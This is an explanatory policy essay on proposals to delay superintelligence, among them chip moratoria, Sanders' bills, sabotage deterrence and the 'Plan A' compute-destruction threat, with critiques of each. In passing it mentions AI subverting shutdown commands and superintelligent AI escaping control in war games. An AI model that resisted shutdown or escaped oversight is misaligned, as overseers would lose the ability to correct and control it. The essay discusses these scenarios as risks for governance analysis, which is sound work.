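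Other supporters of this approach would dismantle the whole supply chain, including the chips already in data centres. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people a premium to hand in unregistered chips. These supporters argue that consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops have improved only slightly in recent years. They also argue that this would take much less surveillance than permanently monitoring everyone's computing. The disruption would still be severe, because the same companies make advanced chips for phones, cars and scientific computers. Governments would have to inspect what each factory produced or accept shortages.

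A moratorium on chip production alone would only slow progress. If the world's AI computing grows 2.5-fold a year and software improves threefold, together they multiply what developers can do by 7.5 each year. With no new chips, only the software gain remains, so developers would need about 22 months to make the progress they now make in a year. Software would probably also improve more slowly without new hardware, which would lengthen the delay.

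In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues wrote that a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly without restricting research, but only if it began before the world had built enough chips for dangerous AI. The stock of AI computing has grown roughly fourfold since then, going by Epoch AI's figures. Dismantling existing chips as well would avoid this problem, but hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses AI on those chips would lose it.

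### A ban on superintelligence and a ban on data centres

Two bills from US Senator Bernie Sanders, neither of which has become law, show the difference between banning a kind of AI and banning the data centres it needs.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before release. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

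Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any existing superintelligence. The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others abroad from building superintelligence.

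The definition is a weak point. The press release describes AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is broader, covering systems that match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" or that people could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some of today's models already meet that broader definition.

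A ban on an ability applies however little computing the developer used, so it does not go out of date as training gets cheaper. But officials can measure a model's abilities only after somebody has trained it, and cheaper training means more people could train one unnoticed. To prevent superintelligence, the department would still need to limit computing or research, and to keep revising that limit.

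Sanders had proposed the other approach earlier in the year, when he introduced the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) on 25 March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez backed it in the House. The bill would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed an AI law that expressly ended the moratorium, according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The conditions in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) go beyond safety, requiring that workers share in the gains from AI and that data centres not raise electricity prices or harm the environment.

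The moratorium would leave existing sites running but ban upgrades, so their owners couldn't fill them with newer chips. Developers could still train better models on the same machines every year, and companies could build data centres in other countries. To limit construction there, the bill would restrict chip exports to countries without similar protections.

The campaign group ControlAI wants superintelligence banned but opposes a moratorium on American data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would invest in better algorithms or move abroad, and that China would carry on. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model like OpenAI's early GPT-2 has fallen from about $43,000 to $73. Over about seven years, that is a fall of roughly 2.5 times a year, though part of it comes from cheaper computing rather than better methods.

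Leahy and Alfour also call the moratorium unilateral disarmament, because data centres serve the economy and the armed forces as well as the pursuit of superintelligence. They prefer an international ban that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to go first. It would include mutual inspection and penalties such as sanctions. But inspectors, like the proposed American department, could not detect superintelligence in advance. They would have to monitor chips and data centres, so ControlAI's plan depends on the same checks as the other proposals.

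Kokotajlo believes the United States could slow AI development in China by restraining only its own companies, because Chinese developers depend heavily on American ideas, leaks and model outputs. He tentatively suggests requiring the leading American companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training, compared with perhaps half for each now. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50% and says compliance would be fairly easy to check. Unlike a moratorium, it would also make AI cheaper for customers.

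### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries might restrain one another without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it, by secretly spoiling a training run or, in the extreme case, by striking the data centre. Each side knows this, so neither tries to build such an AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

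The proposal's clear advantage over a treaty is that it works without trust. It also allows responses well short of war. Hendrycks and his co-authors would make it more stable by improving communication and putting data centres in remote areas, where a strike would kill fewer people. They combine it with export controls and stronger security for model weights, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other small groups that threats would not deter.

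Deterrence works only if each side can tell when the other has gone too far. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that what a rival can see, such as chips and data centres, probably does not show how close a country is to superintelligence. A state might strike a harmless project, or miss a dangerous one that had found a more efficient method. Hendrycks and his co-authors call for rivals to observe and verify each other's work, but that would require much of the same inspection as a treaty.

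Falling training requirements make this problem worse. A project that needs fewer chips is easier to hide and can run in more places, which makes it harder for a rival to find and sabotage. Unlike a fixed limit, a threat can at least be adjusted, because the state making it decides for itself what it finds alarming.

### Threats to destroy each other's computing

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, describes an agreement that includes a threat. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this policy, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen. It puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at between 5% and 20%.

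Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan under which chip makers sell only to licensed customers, all AI chips go to data centres that both countries can audit, and developers publish their research. Capabilities still advance, but slowly, and mainly through more computing. The danger is that if the agreement collapsed, everyone would have far more chips to race with.

The plan's solution to this is mutually assured compute destruction. New American chips would work only while they received coded messages from China, and new Chinese chips would depend on messages from the United States. As a cruder safeguard, each country would build its new data centres within the other's reach. American ones might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize or destroy them with less risk of a world war than if they were on their owner's soil.

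Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from July 2026, argues that the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres may fail when it is needed. In the nuclear case, fear of Russian retaliation keeps the United States from attacking first. In Plan A, the first offence is a secret dash for superintelligence, and the attack on data centres is the response. If the United States cheated, China would know that it would lose its own data centres if it enforced the agreement, so fear of retaliation would protect the state that broke it.

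Enforcement might not help China win the race that followed. The cheating country could save copies of its model weights and methods before it lost its machines. Both countries would also keep some older computing hardware in storage, most of it American. Forethought estimates that China would fall from having about half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth. To prevent quick rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, which by then might make up most of the economy.

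In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo agreed that the cost of destroying computing would be huge but said it should be, because otherwise countries would threaten to do it over tariffs. He argued that a country would then resort to it only against something worse, such as a rival about to make that country powerless, and would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy.

That reply is sound but incomplete, because a country also has to believe that enforcement would prevent the worse outcome. Suppose losing its data centres would be a tenth as bad for a country as being conquered or wiped out. It should then enforce the agreement only if doing so lowers the chance of that disaster by more than ten percentage points. Destroying most of the world's computing could plausibly achieve this if the danger is an AI that might escape everyone's control, but it might not if the danger is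 a rival that has already copied its weights and would keep ten times as much computing. The threat is therefore credible mainly between governments that fear the AI itself, and Forethought doubts that every future president will fear it.

Leaders may also have little time to decide. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much computing makes a runaway burst of AI-led research about five times faster. The plan allows computing to grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. At that rate, a burst that would otherwise take a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A commenter on the forum version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that this is far too fast, because some experiments take a week however many chips a developer has. Even if the commenter is right, leaders could have only weeks to detect a violation,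 agree on what it meant and give up a large part of their economy.

Forethought mentions letting reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy before anyone checked it. Its main alternative is to stop building chips and data centres and let software improve slowly. A cheat would have less computing to exploit, and governments could still switch to Plan A later. However, better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and it reduces the computing those projects need. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

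Kokotajlo also argues that secret projects would stay behind open ones. The AI Futures Project studied a case in which China hides a cluster of smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. If such a small project could reach superintelligence in two years, he reasons, the open projects, with vastly more computing power, could do it in a few months. This holds for Plan A, where legal development continues. In a complete halt, legal projects stop advancing, and a secret one can overtake them if it has enough years and training keeps getting cheaper. A stricter halt therefore depends more on finding the last hidden chips.

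Kokotajlo doubts that a complete halt would outlast a change of president, which is one reason he prefers Plan A. He still puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. He has run about a hundred war games on AI with various players. In these games, the United States and China quite often agree to unplug their data centres, but usually after a superintelligent AI has already escaped control.
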